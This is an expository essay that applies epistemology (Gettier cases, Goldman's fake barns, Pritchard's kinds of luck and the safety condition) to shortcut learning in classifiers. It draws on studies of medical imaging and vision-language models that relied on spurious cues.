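# Shortcut learning and the fake-barn case: are classifiers that use spurious cues right by environmental luck?

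## What knowledge requires and how a classifier reaches an answer

Shortcut learning is a common failing of machine-learning systems, in which a program solves its task using a feature that merely accompanies what its makers want it to detect. A classifier is a trained program that assigns an input, such as a photograph, to one of several classes. In the standard example, a classifier may identify cows by the grass they usually stand on. Its answers are then right wherever cows and grass occur together, but wrong when a cow is on a beach.

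Engineers mostly treat shortcut learning as a performance problem. It also belongs to epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge. For some sixty years, epistemologists have studied people who have good grounds for a true belief and still seem not to know, such as Henry, who sees a real barn in a district full of fake ones. Vandenburgh (2023) applied this work to classifiers in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, arguing that people should trust a system's outputs only if they are in a position to know that those outputs are correct, and that knowledge takes more than a high rate of right answers. A narrower question is what kind of luck, if any, is involved when a classifier reaches a right answer through the wrong feature.

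### Justified true belief and the stopped clock

Knowledge here means knowing that something is the case, such as that Vienna is the capital of Austria, rather than knowing Vienna or knowing how to ride a bicycle. On the textbook analysis, a person knows that *p* if and only if *p* is true, the person believes that *p*, and the person is justified in believing it. Philosophers abbreviate these conditions to "justified true belief".

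Knowledge requires truth because nobody can know a falsehood, however confident they feel. Belief here means full belief, which is closer to having settled a question than to leaning one way on it. The justification condition rules out lucky guesses. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001), William flips a coin and becomes convinced, for no particular reason, that it will land tails. It does, but hardly anyone would say he knew it would. According to the same entry, the analysis of knowledge as justified true belief should not be thought of as an ancient orthodoxy, since the people who spelled it out in the twentieth century were mainly its critics.

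*Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?* (Gettier, 1963) made the lasting objection to the view that knowledge is justified true belief. It starts from two modest assumptions: a person can be justified in believing something false, and a person who is justified in believing one thing and correctly deduces another from it is justified in believing that too. In one of its examples, Smith has strong evidence that Jones will get a certain job, and has just counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. He concludes that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. Unknown to Smith, he himself will get the job, and he also has ten coins in his pocket. Smith believes the conclusion, it is true, and he has good evidence for it, but he plainly does not know it.

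Bertrand Russell's stopped clock is a simpler case that raises the same problem without any deduction about coins. In the version in *Knowing What Knowing Is* (Hetherington, 2018), you walk past a clock, see that it shows 9:12, and correctly believe that it is 9:12. But the clock stopped at 9:12 the day before. Your belief is true and rests on the kind of evidence people ordinarily rely on. Still, the hands would have shown 9:12 whatever the time was, and if you had come by twenty minutes later, you would have formed a false belief with just as much confidence. Russell used the case to show that some true beliefs are not knowledge. After Gettier, it also became a standard counterexample to the view that knowledge is justified true belief, because the person looking at the clock has done nothing wrong.

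According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gettier Problems*, cases of this sort share two features. The support for the belief is good but leaves room for error, and some odd circumstance makes the belief true anyway. Nearly all epistemologists accept that such beliefs are not knowledge, but they have never agreed on what to add to the three conditions to exclude them.

Much also depends on what "justified" means. Process reliabilism, an account that suits machines unusually well, holds that a belief is justified if the process that formed it mostly yields true beliefs (Goldman, 1979, *What Is Justified Belief?*). Perception and memory meet this standard, but wishful thinking and guesswork don't. The process need not be perfect, and Goldman leaves the required success rate vague, though it must surely be well above one half. On this view, the person who reads the stopped clock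 has a justified belief, because reading clocks is a good way to tell the time, so the counterexample still holds.

The view suits machines because it does not require the believer to be able to give an argument or reason. For Goldman, a process is anything that maps inputs to outputs in a regular way, with beliefs as the outputs. A classifier literally maps inputs to outputs, and engineers routinely measure how often its outputs are true.

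### Training, test and deployment

Engineers build an image classifier from a large collection of photographs that people have labelled, for example as "cow" or "no cow". The classifier calculates a score for each label from a photograph's pixel values and outputs the label with the highest score. This calculation depends on a great many adjustable numbers. Training adjusts them in small steps, over many passes through the labelled photographs, so that the outputs match the labels more often.

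Nobody defines a cow for the classifier. The labels record which photographs contain cows, but not which part of each photograph the label refers to. If every cow in the collection stands on grass, and no other photograph shows grass, a calculation that responds to grass matches the labels as well as one that responds to cows. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) illustrates this with a toy problem about stars and moons, in which nothing in the training data indicates which of several successful rules the network's makers intended.

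A program might also match its training labels by memorising the photographs, which would be useless. To guard against that, engineers hold back part of the collection, called the test set, before training and then measure the program's accuracy on it. They usually split the collection at random, which makes the test valuable because the test photographs are then new examples of the same kind. But the random split also limits what the test can detect, because any regularity found throughout the collection will, barring an unlucky draw, appear in both parts. If the cows in the training photographs stand on grass, so do the cows in the test photographs, and a program that relies on the grass will still score well.

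Then comes deployment, when people put the program to work on cases from wherever they happen to need it. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatise on the theory of deep learning, the standard theory rests on a contract that training and test examples come from the same source, and deployment often breaks that contract. The name for the break is distribution shift: a difference between the cases met in deployment and those met in training. If *P* stands for the training source and *Q* for the deployment source, the error that matters in deployment splits into two parts:

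error on *Q* = error on *P* + (error on *Q* − error on *P*)

A larger test set gives a better estimate of the first part but no information about the part in brackets. Anyone who trusts a classifier in deployment because of its good test score has to assume that the part in brackets is small. *Robustness quantification* (2025) points out that practitioners often make this assumption without stating it.

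The gap between a classifier's accuracy in familiar and unfamiliar settings can be large. Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, trained a classifier on wildlife photographs from fixed cameras in the American Southwest. It mislabelled 19% of test images from camera locations used in training and 41% of those from new locations, although the region and species were the same. More recent and much larger models still have this problem. Santamaria, Isaza and Giraldo (2026), in *WildIng*, report that a model adapted to African wildlife images reached 84.77% accuracy on African data and 16.17% on American data, though differences in species may account for some of the drop.

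### A classifier that runs on grass

A simpler, hypothetical classifier outputs "cow" when there is grass in the photograph and "no cow" otherwise. Real networks combine many features, but they can show a similar tendency. Geirhos and colleagues describe networks that appear to classify cows perfectly well until the cows are shown away from grass.

In this example, the target is the cow, which the classifier is meant to detect. The cue is grass, the input feature that the classifier's answer depends on. Grass is a shortcut because it occurs with cows in the training data but is not what the task is about. An output of "cow" is a positive verdict. The classifier's home environment is the range of cases like those in training, in which cows and grass occur together.

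Photographs fall into four kinds, and the classifier's performance on each kind is fixed, so only the mix of kinds can vary. The table gives invented figures for two mixes, one for a test set from the home environment and one for a set of roadside photographs from hill country where nearly every field is empty.

| Kind of photograph | Output | Right? | Share of test set | Share of roadside set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
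| Cow on grass | "cow" | yes | 49% | 10% |
| Grass, no cow | "cow" | no | 2% | 90% |
| Cow, no grass | "no cow" | no | 1% | 0% |
| No cow, no grass | "no cow" | yes | 48% | 0% |

Accuracy is the sum of the shares in the rows where the answer is right. It is 49% + 48% = 97% on the test set and 10% on the roadside set, although the classifier is the same.

The arithmetic also shows exactly how a high test score can fail to measure performance on another kind of case. Each kind of photograph counts toward the score in proportion to its share of the test set. Empty fields make up 2% of the test photographs, so the classifier can get every one of them wrong and lose only two percentage points. If the test set had no empty fields, the score would be the same whether the classifier always got them right or always got them wrong.

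A classifier that responds to the animal's shape and misclassifies three photographs in every hundred, whatever the background, also scores 97% on the test set. Someone who had only the scores could not tell which classifier would be useful in the hills. Goldman makes a related point about people, that a belief about a whole population is less justified when it rests on instances from a narrow sector of it. An engineer who concludes from the 97% that the classifier recognises cows in general is in the same position.

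One photograph in the test set shows a brown cow on an Alpine pasture, in focus and in the middle of the frame. The classifier correctly outputs "cow", but it would have given the same answer if somebody had painted out the cow and left the pasture.

This right answer meets the truth condition for knowledge. Whether a program can believe anything is disputed, and Vandenburgh avoids that dispute by making the human user the believer. Here, "belief" means whatever state of the model plays the part that belief plays in a person, which in this case is the state that settles the answer as "cow".

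Justification is harder to assess. By the reliabilist standard, the classifier seems reliable at home, where 49 of every 51 positive verdicts are true, or about 96%. In the hills, the same process gives a true positive verdict one time in ten. Vandenburgh notes that reliabilism is concerned with accuracy over the relevant situations, and that reliability in deployment often falls below accuracy on a curated test set. Somebody therefore has to decide which situations are relevant before we can use reliabilism to judge whether the classifier's verdict on the Alpine cow is justified.

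The classifier's answer still looks somewhat lucky, because the animal played no part in producing it. The same is true of a stopped clock that shows the right time, since the actual time has no effect on its hands. But the clock is right by coincidence, whereas cows are often found on grass because they eat it. For that reason, one may think that grass indicates cows roughly as smoke indicates fire, and that the classifier's answer is a decent candidate for knowledge.

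Anyone who calls the classifier's answer luck because of the painted-out cow has to say which kind of luck it is. It could be like the clock case, where the evidence itself is disconnected from the fact, or like Henry's case among the fake barns, where the problem is in the surroundings. Both descriptions could also be wrong. If grass was never a good ground for answering "cow", the right answer is closer to William's coin than to a Gettier case, since Gettier's puzzle concerns only justified beliefs.

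## Two ways of being right by luck: Gettier's cases and the fake barns

### Henry and the façades

Goldman (1976), in *Discrimination and Perceptual Knowledge*, told Henry's story in two stages. In the first, Henry is driving through the countryside with his son, naming things for him as they pass: a cow, a tractor, a silo, a barn. Each looks typical of its kind. Henry has excellent eyesight and a clear view, and the road is quiet enough for him to look properly. He has no doubt that the last object is a barn, and it is one. Most people would say that he knows it.

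Goldman then adds that, unknown to Henry, the district he has just entered is full of papier-mâché façades that look exactly like barns from the road but have no back walls or interiors. Henry has not come across one yet, and the barn in front of him is real. But if a façade had stood in its place, he would have called it a barn just as confidently. Goldman expects people who hear this to take back the claim that Henry knows he is seeing a barn. Many do, although some philosophers dispute the verdict. The puzzle is why the façades should matter, since Henry has not looked at one.

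The account of knowledge as justified true belief cannot explain why Henry would know in one stage but not the other. His belief is true in both, and he has the same evidence in both, which is how the object looks from the road. If knowledge were just justified true belief, he would know in both stages or in neither.

Goldman's own earlier theory, from 1967, cannot explain why Henry fails to know either. On that theory, a person knows a fact only if the fact itself helped to cause the belief. In an example that Hauptli quotes in *Hauptli's Lectures on Goldman's "A Causal Theory of Knowing"*, someone sees solidified lava all over the countryside and concludes that a nearby mountain erupted centuries ago. The person knows about the eruption if an unbroken causal chain runs from it to the belief, but not otherwise, however good the inference. The theory also gives the right answer about the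 stopped clock. But the barn does cause Henry's belief, in the ordinary way, by reflecting light into his eyes. Goldman admits that the theory fails here, and the 1976 paper drops the causal requirement.

The paper also considers two proposals by other philosophers. Peter Unger had suggested that a person knows something only if it is not at all accidental that the person is right. This fits Henry, who seems to be right by accident once the façades are in the story, but Goldman objects that "accidental" needs explaining as much as "knows" does. The other proposal is that knowledge requires a justification that no further truth would destroy. Under this proposal Henry doesn't know, because learning that the district was full of façades would destroy his justification for believing that he sees a barn.

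But for almost any justification, there is some misleading truth that would destroy it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Luck* retells an example by Keith Lehrer and Thomas Paxson, in which a teacher sees a student, Tom Grabit, steal a library book. Unknown to the teacher, Tom's mother has said that Tom was thousands of miles away and that his identical twin was in the library. Anyone who learned only that she had said this would have to doubt that Tom was the thief. But the mother is delusional and the twin does not exist, so surely the teacher knew all along that Tom stole the book.

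Goldman answers that a person knows something is so only if they can distinguish the actual situation from every relevant possible situation in which it is not so. Henry cannot tell a barn from a façade when he sees it from the road. In ordinary country that hardly matters, because a façade is a far-fetched possibility there. Goldman stresses that a façade could in principle have stood in the barn's place in any district, but the many façades in this one make that possibility relevant.

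Goldman asks whether the façades would still undermine knowledge if they stood only in Sweden, or if a single one had once stood there but was now gone. He stays officially neutral on whether such questions have one correct answer. The rest of the paper turns the idea into a formal test for perceptual knowledge.

### The sheep behind the dog

Henry's position seems quite unlike that of Smith, who correctly concluded that the man who would get the job had ten coins in his pocket. The difference is easier to see if we compare Henry's case with a Gettier case that also involves looking at something in the countryside. Roderick Chisholm gave one in *Theory of Knowledge* (1977). In the version in Pritchard's *Anti-luck epistemology and the Gettier problem* (2015), a farmer looks into a field, in good light and at close range, and sees what he takes to be a sheep, so he believes that there is a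 sheep in the field. He is looking at a hairy dog, but there is a sheep in the field, standing behind the dog where he can't see it.

The farmer's belief is true and rests on the kind of evidence farmers rely on every day, yet he does not know there is a sheep in the field. Goldman's old causal theory handles this case well, because the sheep played no part in causing the belief. If the sheep had not been there, the farmer would have believed the same thing. Henry's belief, by contrast, was caused by the barn. If the ground had been bare, he would not have believed he was looking at a barn.

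Pritchard calls the farmer's luck intervening luck, because something comes between his belief and the fact that makes it true. He calls Henry's luck environmental luck, because Henry sees the barn directly and clearly but is in a place where a belief based on the look of a barn could very easily have been false.

Pritchard (2010), in *Achievements, Luck and Value*, explains the contrast with a skilled archer called Archie. In one version, Archie aims well and shoots. A gust of wind blows the arrow off course, but by chance another gust blows it back, and it hits the target. Archie has shown skill and succeeded, but he succeeded because of the winds. In another version there is no wind, and Archie picks a target, shoots well and hits it. Unknown to him, every other target he could have picked has a force field around it that would have repelled the arrow.

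Archie could easily have missed in either version, in the first if the second gust had not come and in the other if he had picked a different target. Pritchard still counts the hit on the unprotected target as an achievement, because the force fields did not affect the arrow and the hit was due entirely to Archie's skill. He counts the hit with the two gusts as mere luck because the gusts acted on the arrow.

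The archer's two shots match the two cases of belief quite closely. Kelp's *In Defence of Virtue Epistemology* (2011) matches the protected targets to the façades in Henry's case and the one unprotected target to the real barn. The farmer's case can be matched with the gusts in the same way. The dog leads the farmer's belief astray, as the first gust did the arrow, and the hidden sheep happens to make the belief true, as the second gust happened to bring the arrow back to the target.

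Kelp gives two examples of environmental luck that are more ordinary than force fields and papier-mâché barns. In the first, Liz looks out of her kitchen window, sees her colleague Tony walk past, and believes that it is Tony. She doesn't know that Tony has an identical twin, who is visiting for the first time and is just around the corner. If she had looked a couple of minutes later, she would have seen the twin and taken him for Tony. In the second, Gina, a diamond expert, picks a stone at random from a handful of fakes that includes one real diamond. She happens to pick the real one, checks it, and correctly believes that it is a diamond. Her method is good and detects every kind of fake except a new one, which its makers have kept secret. Unluckily for her, the fakes in the handful are all of that kind.

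### Luck that does no harm

Knowledge is compatible with some kinds of luck. Carter, in *A Problem for Pritchard's Anti-Luck Virtue Epistemology*, gives the example of Emma, who learns an obscure fact about Napoleon from an excellent history professor. She is in that professor's class only because of a computer glitch in the registrar's office. Otherwise she would have had a less knowledgeable teacher who never mentioned the fact. Emma is lucky to know the fact, but she does know it. Carter also mentions James, who has narrowly survived a car crash. James is lucky to have any true beliefs at all, but nobody would say that the crash took away his knowledge.

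Carter calls this situational luck. Pritchard discusses a similar kind, evidential luck, which is luck in having the evidence one has. The harmful kind is veritic luck, where the belief is true by luck, given how the person came to hold it. Carter's example is a gambler who bets correctly that a fair coin will land heads. However confident the gambler feels, the same method would have been wrong half the time.

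Carter points out that the difference shows in the grammar. Emma is lucky that she has a true belief, while the gambler is lucky that the belief he has is true. The two kinds of luck differ in whether we hold the person's grounds fixed when we ask what else might have happened. Once Emma has heard the fact from a reliable professor, her belief is very unlikely to be wrong. Similarly, a hiker who comes round a bend just in time to see a cow is lucky to have seen it, but not lucky to be right that it is a cow.

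Whether Henry's luck is of the harmless kind depends on what his grounds are for believing that he sees a barn. If they consist only of how the building looks from the road, he could have had the same grounds in front of a façade and been wrong. Pritchard understands them this way, since the look is all the evidence Henry has. If they also included the fact that this building is a barn, he could not have been wrong on those grounds, and his only luck would be in having come upon a real barn.

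### Safety

The phrase "could easily have been false" needs an exact meaning. Philosophers use the idea of a possible world, which is a complete way that things could have gone. A possible world is close if it differs little from the actual world. For Pritchard, an event is lucky if it happens in the actual world but not in a wide class of close worlds that share the relevant starting conditions. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some philosophers instead prefer to define luck as a lack of control.

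A belief is right by luck, in the harmful sense, if in a wide class of close worlds the person forms a belief on the same basis and it is false. Safety rules this out. In the form that Pritchard gives it, the condition comes to this:

A true belief is safe if and only if beliefs formed on the same basis are true in all the closest possible worlds and nearly all the other close ones.

Errors in distant worlds don't count against safety at all. There is no sharp line between the closest worlds and the distant ones, and Pritchard describes a tolerance for error that grows gradually with distance.

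Closeness differs from probability. Pritchard compares buying a lottery ticket with betting, at roughly the same long odds, that he will win the 100 metres at the next Olympics. The world in which the ticket wins is close, since only a few balls would have to fall differently, whereas a great deal would have to change for Pritchard to win the race. This explains why someone who reads in a reliable newspaper that their ticket has lost knows that it has, while someone who infers this from the long odds does not, even though a misprint is more likely than a win. So the fact that 96% of the grass classifier's positive verdicts are true at home does not settle whether any particular verdict is safe.

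Carter records that Pritchard first required the belief to be true in most close worlds and later in nearly all, if not all, of them. Lottery cases require a strict condition, but a very strict one would rule out ordinary knowledge of things we have not seen for ourselves. Pritchard (2012), in *Anti-Luck Virtue Epistemology*, gives the example of Ernie, who drops a bag of rubbish down the chute in his block of flats and a few minutes later believes that it is in the basement. If the chute is in good order, Ernie knows this. If the bag very nearly caught on a snag halfway down, he doesn't.

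We also have to decide which beliefs to look at in the close worlds. Suppose Mathema works out 12 × 13 on a calculator that, unknown to her, is broken and gives random answers. It happens to show 156, which is correct. Her belief that 12 × 13 = 156 could not have been false, because 12 × 13 is 156 in every possible world. But she plainly does not know the answer. Pritchard concludes that we have to look at every belief the person would form in the same way, including beliefs in other propositions, such as the wrong answers the calculator might have shown.

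Henry's belief is unsafe because he could easily have looked at some other object by the road and, forming his belief in the same way, believed something false. If safety concerned only his belief about this building, one could argue that his belief was safe, since the real barn could not easily have been a papier-mâché fake.

The farmer's belief is unsafe as well. The sheep could easily have wandered into the next field while the dog stayed where it was, and he would then have had a false belief on the same basis. Pritchard concludes that neither belief is knowledge, because each could easily have been false. This supports safety as a condition on knowledge, but it also means that safety cannot distinguish the two kinds of luck.

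Replacing safety with another condition would not help either. The best-known alternative, sensitivity, requires that the person would not have held the belief if it had been false. The farmer fails this condition because he would still have believed there was a sheep if the sheep had gone, and Henry fails it because he would still have believed there was a barn if the object had been a façade. But Ernie also fails it, even when the chute works and the bag is in the basement, because he would still have believed the bag was there if it had got stuck. Sensitivity therefore implies that Ernie doesn't know something he does know, which is one of Pritchard's reasons for preferring safety.

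Another of Pritchard's examples shows that a belief can be safe without being knowledge. Temp reads the temperature of a room from a thermometer that is broken and fluctuates at random. A hidden helper controls the heating and, each time Temp looks, brings the room to whatever temperature the thermometer shows. Temp's beliefs are always true and could not easily have been false, but he does not know the temperature, because the room is being adjusted to match the thermometer when the thermometer should be responding to the room.

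Temp's case makes it clear that there are two separate things to check.

| Case | Was the link between ground and fact working? | Could the same ground easily have misled? |
|---|---|---|
| Henry in ordinary country | yes | no |
| Henry among the façades | yes | yes |
| The farmer and the hidden sheep | no | yes |
| Temp and the hidden helper | no | no |

Safety concerns only the last column. The difference between Henry and the farmer is in the middle one.

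### Did the link fail, or might it have failed?

Pritchard describes that difference as one between contact and a gap. Henry's eyesight puts him in touch with the fact that he is looking at a barn. In standard Gettier cases there is, in Pritchard's words, "a kind of fissure between ability and fact", even though the belief is true. Pritchard does not offer this as a test, but it is easy to turn into one. When a right answer could easily have been wrong, the luck is intervening if the link between the answer's ground and the fact failed and something else made the answer right. The luck is environmental if the link held but might easily have failed. The test applies only if the ground has some link with the fact to begin with. William's coin toss had none, so his belief that the coin would land tails is an example of neither kind of luck.

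A case that Goldman takes from Marshall Swain shows where the test needs care. In a dark room, someone believes that there is a candle a few yards ahead, and there is, but the person sees it only through hidden mirrors that make it look as though it were directly in view. Goldman explains the case much as he explains the barns, by saying that the mirrors make us take seriously the possibility that the candle is really behind the person. But the case belongs with the farmer's. The candle causes the belief, as the barn causes Henry's, but the belief is about where the candle is, and the mirrors made it appear straight ahead. It was a coincidence that it appeared where it stood. The test therefore has to check the link between the ground and the exact thing believed, because contact with the right object is not enough.

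The brown cow on the Alpine pasture does not fit the test neatly. The image showed a real cow, not a dog mistaken for one, on real pasture of the kind where cows graze. But the cow contributed nothing to the classifier's answer, whereas the barn Henry saw produced his belief.

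## What shortcut learning is and how it has been shown

The grass classifier is a thought experiment, but the question of its luck matters because real networks often work the same way. Much of the best evidence comes from medicine, where a network can rely on a bad cue for a long time without anyone noticing because it scores well on tests.

### The definition and the stars-and-moons experiment

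Geirhos and colleagues define a shortcut as a rule that works on the training data and on new examples of the same kind, but fails when conditions change. Most rules a network might follow do not fit the training data at all, and some fit it but fail on new examples. Of the rules that pass both tests, the one the network's makers intended also works when conditions change, and the others are shortcuts. Geirhos and colleagues use the word only for the rule, but this report also uses it for the cue behind the rule.

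Their experiment with stars and moons shows how this happens. Every star in the training images was in the top right or bottom left, and every moon was in the top left or bottom right. Position therefore predicted the label as well as shape did, and so did the number of white pixels, because the moons were smaller. A small three-layer network trained on these images classified new ones easily as long as the stars and moons were in the same corners as in training. When they were elsewhere, the network did no better than random guessing, so it had learned position and not shape.

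The network's design helped produce this result, because each pixel position has its own adjustable numbers, which makes position easy to learn. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, which detects the same small patterns anywhere in the image, could not have taken this shortcut.

Their definition requires a shortcut to fail elsewhere. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of the field, instead defines shortcuts by the purpose of the task. Whoever sets the task decides which input features are relevant. A correlation between any other feature and the target is spurious, and a model takes a shortcut when it relies on such a correlation. In the survey's main example, a model is supposed to sort birds into waterbirds and landbirds by their appearance but uses the background. If the task were to sort them by habitat, the background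 would be relevant and the bird's appearance would be the shortcut.

According to the survey, a spurious correlation can be perfect, so a model could rely on a shortcut and never make a mistake. For Geirhos and colleagues, however, a rule that never failed would not be a shortcut. The two definitions agree about grass but differ on cues that hold almost everywhere.

Training often settles on the shortcut even when the relevant features are also available. The survey's main explanations are that the shortcut may be simpler to learn and that it may be less noisy than the relevant features.

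Animals take shortcuts too. Geirhos and colleagues recount a colleague's story about rats that seemed to find their way through a maze by telling colours apart, although rats have poor colour vision. The rats were smelling the paint, and once the experimenters controlled for smell, the ability disappeared. Researchers expose shortcuts in networks in much the same way, by breaking the link between the cue and the target and measuring how accuracy changes. They either alter the cue or test the network on data where the link does not hold.

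### Pneumonia and the hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital and Indiana University's hospitals. They trained a network to detect pneumonia using X-rays from the NIH and Mount Sinai, then measured its AUC, the chance that it gives a higher score to a random patient with pneumonia than to a random patient without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect network has an AUC of 1. The AUC was 0.931 on new X-rays from the NIH and Mount Sinai and 0.815 on those from Indiana.

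The cue was the hospital where the X-ray was taken. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of the X-rays had a pneumonia label, against 1.2% at NIH, so anyone who knew where an X-ray came from could make a good guess about the disease. A rule that ignored the image and ranked patients only by their hospital's pneumonia rate reached an AUC of 0.861. A separate network trained to name the hospital was right for more than 99.9% of the X-rays from each of these two hospitals. The metal tokens that technicians place on patients to mark left or right were a strong clue, but most regions of an image were enough to identify the hospital.

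A network that can recognise the hospital does not necessarily use that information to detect pneumonia. To test whether it would, Zech and colleagues built five training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. The overall pneumonia rate was 5% in all five, and only the share of pneumonia cases from each hospital varied.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC at the training hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
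|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the pneumonia rates were equal, the network did as well on X-rays from Indiana as on those from the training hospitals. The more the rates differed, the better it did on the training hospitals' X-rays and the worse it did on Indiana's. The Indiana figures are rough, since only 39 of those X-rays showed pneumonia, but the pattern is the same whichever hospital had the higher rate.

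The network trained on the natural mix had an AUC of 0.931 when the X-rays of both hospitals were ranked together, but 0.805 on Mount Sinai's X-rays alone and 0.733 on NIH's alone. The AUC was probably lower within each hospital because recognising the hospital doesn't help when all the patients come from the same one.

### Covid-19 and the source of the images

Developers of the first Covid-19 classifiers had few X-rays of Covid patients, so they took all the positive images from one collection and all the negative ones from another. The source of an image therefore predicted the disease perfectly, whereas at Mount Sinai and NIH the hospital was only a good predictor. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such classifiers with 408 positive images from scientific publications and websites and 112,120 negative ones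 from NIH. A classifier trained on these images could separate them by any consistent difference between the two collections, even one unrelated to the disease.

The classifiers did well on new images from the same two collections, but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. DeGrave and colleagues checked other explanations for the drop, but simpler networks did no better, and the drop remained when the team counted an X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of Covid on it. Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* reports that the team audited hundreds of models, because chance in training means that one set of instructions can produce many different classifiers.

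To find the cues, the researchers used saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect the output. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but often highlighted the left-right markers, arrows or edges of the image. Saliency maps are only suggestive, so the researchers also edited the images. When they swapped the left-right markers between one Covid-positive and one Covid-negative X-ray, the classifier's odds of Covid rose about a millionfold for the negative image and fell by a factor of nearly 300 for the positive one. They also swapped a thousand random patches of the same size, and almost none had as large an effect. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top corners of the image also raised the odds, because the positive images tended to show the shoulders higher up.

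But some cues carried over to the new hospitals. In Spain, too, patients were positioned differently in positive and negative images, and networks could recognise a patient's sex in both places. If Covid is more common in the same sex at both, a classifier that relies on sex will do better than chance at both. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that good results at a second hospital do not prove that a classifier detects the disease. The two definitions of a shortcut differ on such cues, since by the survey's definition they are shortcuts even if they never cause an error.

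### Beer, beans and knees

Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024), in *The risk of shortcutting in deep learning algorithms for medical imaging research*, trained networks to predict from knee X-rays whether patients avoided refried beans or beer, a task that should have been impossible. The AUC was 0.63 for beans and 0.73 for beer, according to Health Imaging's *How AI 'cheating' could impact algorithm reliability*. Even without testing the networks at a second hospital, it is clear that they relied on something other than the effects of beans or beer on the knee.

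The researchers suspected that the networks were using cues such as the clinic and the X-ray equipment. *Algorithmic shortcutting in medical image analysis* (Koback, Hill and colleagues, 2024) had already shown, on the same collection of images, that a network could identify the clinical centre with over 95% accuracy and that patients differed considerably from centre to centre. Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer* describes attempts to remove the suspected cues as only marginally successful, because the networks picked up other patterns instead. The networks could also predict the year an X-ray was taken.

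Hill and colleagues acknowledge that a network's ability to detect something like the year does not show that it uses that information for another task. They therefore established that shortcuts were available and that the networks found some, but not exactly which ones. Some may reflect real patterns in the population rather than accidents of the data. Beer drinking varies with age and sex, and *RoentMod*, a paper on chest X-rays, notes that networks can estimate both from an image. A network that infers from a knee X-ray that the patient is a young man could use a real difference in who drinks beer.

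### Where cues come from

A cue can accompany its target for different reasons, and the reason affects what kind of luck a right answer involves. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* separates correlations that exist in the world from those that arise only from how people collected the data. Habitat is a clear example of the first kind, since cows tend to be found on grass and ducks on water whether or not anyone photographs them.

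Other correlations arise because a common cause produces both the cue and the target. DeGrave gives an example in an article by the Allen School (2021), the computer science school where the Covid study's authors worked. A system might judge from an X-ray that the patient is elderly and infer that Covid is more likely. Age changes how the chest looks and, in DeGrave's example, also makes the disease more common. DeGrave says this shortcut "is not wrong per se", but that doctors would not expect it and could not see the system using it.

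The distinction between habitat and common cause is not sharp. The survey treats the waterbirds as a case of common cause, because a bird's build and abilities determine both where it lives and which class it belongs to.

The left-right markers on the Covid images belong to the other group. The disease doesn't affect the style of a marker, and the link existed only because developers had combined two collections. Such a link can be perfect within a collection and absent everywhere else, as in the survey's example of a set of bird photographs in which only the waterbird pictures have a photographer's signature.

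The hospital in the pneumonia study falls between these groups. The metal tokens have no connection with pneumonia, but Mount Sinai's patients were different, since most of its X-rays came from inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department. Part of the gap may have come from labelling, because the system that labelled Mount Sinai's X-rays counted pneumonia as present even when a radiologist mentioned it only as a possibility.

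Zech and colleagues also mention a cue that is an effect of the target. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest tube, so X-rays labelled as showing a collapsed lung often show a tube. A network that detects the tube might do well at many hospitals, but it would be of little use in an emergency department, where the patients who most need a diagnosis have no tube yet.

### Vision-language and reasoning models

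Geirhos and colleagues warned in 2020 that larger datasets would not remove shortcuts, because large collections have systematic biases too. The pneumonia and Covid networks each learned their tasks from fewer than 200,000 X-rays. Vision-language models, which answer questions about images, learn from far larger and more varied collections, and experiments from 2025 and 2026 show that they still rely on shortcuts.

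*Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a test in which researchers showed a model images of an object's usual surroundings without the object. The model reported the missing object in 61.2% of images that showed only the background, and in 64.8% of images from which they had digitally removed the object. Further training aimed at these errors reduced these rates to between 12% and 23%.

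Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) ran a wider test, of 124 cues, in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*. An umbrella, for instance, may lead a model to answer that it is raining in a sunny picture. For each cue, the researchers generated images in which it pointed to the wrong answer, and tested 15 models on them with multiple-choice questions. OpenAI's o3, which reasons at length before answering, got 85.5% of ordinary questions right and 50.0% of those with a misleading cue. Guessing would give about 41%. These figures do not show how often shortcuts mislead such models in everyday use, because the researchers started from questions that another model, GPT-4o, had got wrong, and kept only cues that had clearly misled at least one of three models.

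In the same study, training one model on images with misleading cues raised its accuracy from 35.2% to 78.4% on cues absent from that training. But its performance on ordinary questions fell by 14%, which suggests that the shortcuts had produced some of its right answers and so were not merely defects.

Models also depend on what usually goes together when they count. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, altered familiar images, for example by adding a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo, and asked models to count. Average accuracy was 17.05%, and it rose by 21.09 percentage points when the researchers removed the backgrounds. Gavrikov, Ghanem and Eldesokey (2026), in *CounterCount*, compared ordinary pictures with altered ones, such as a rabbit with four ears. Across 16 models, accuracy fell from 91.6% on the ordinary pictures to 49.5% on the altered ones,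 while people scored 98.9% and 97.5%. In most of their errors, the models gave the usual number. A model that in effect uses the rabbit as a cue for the number of its ears is right about every ordinary rabbit.

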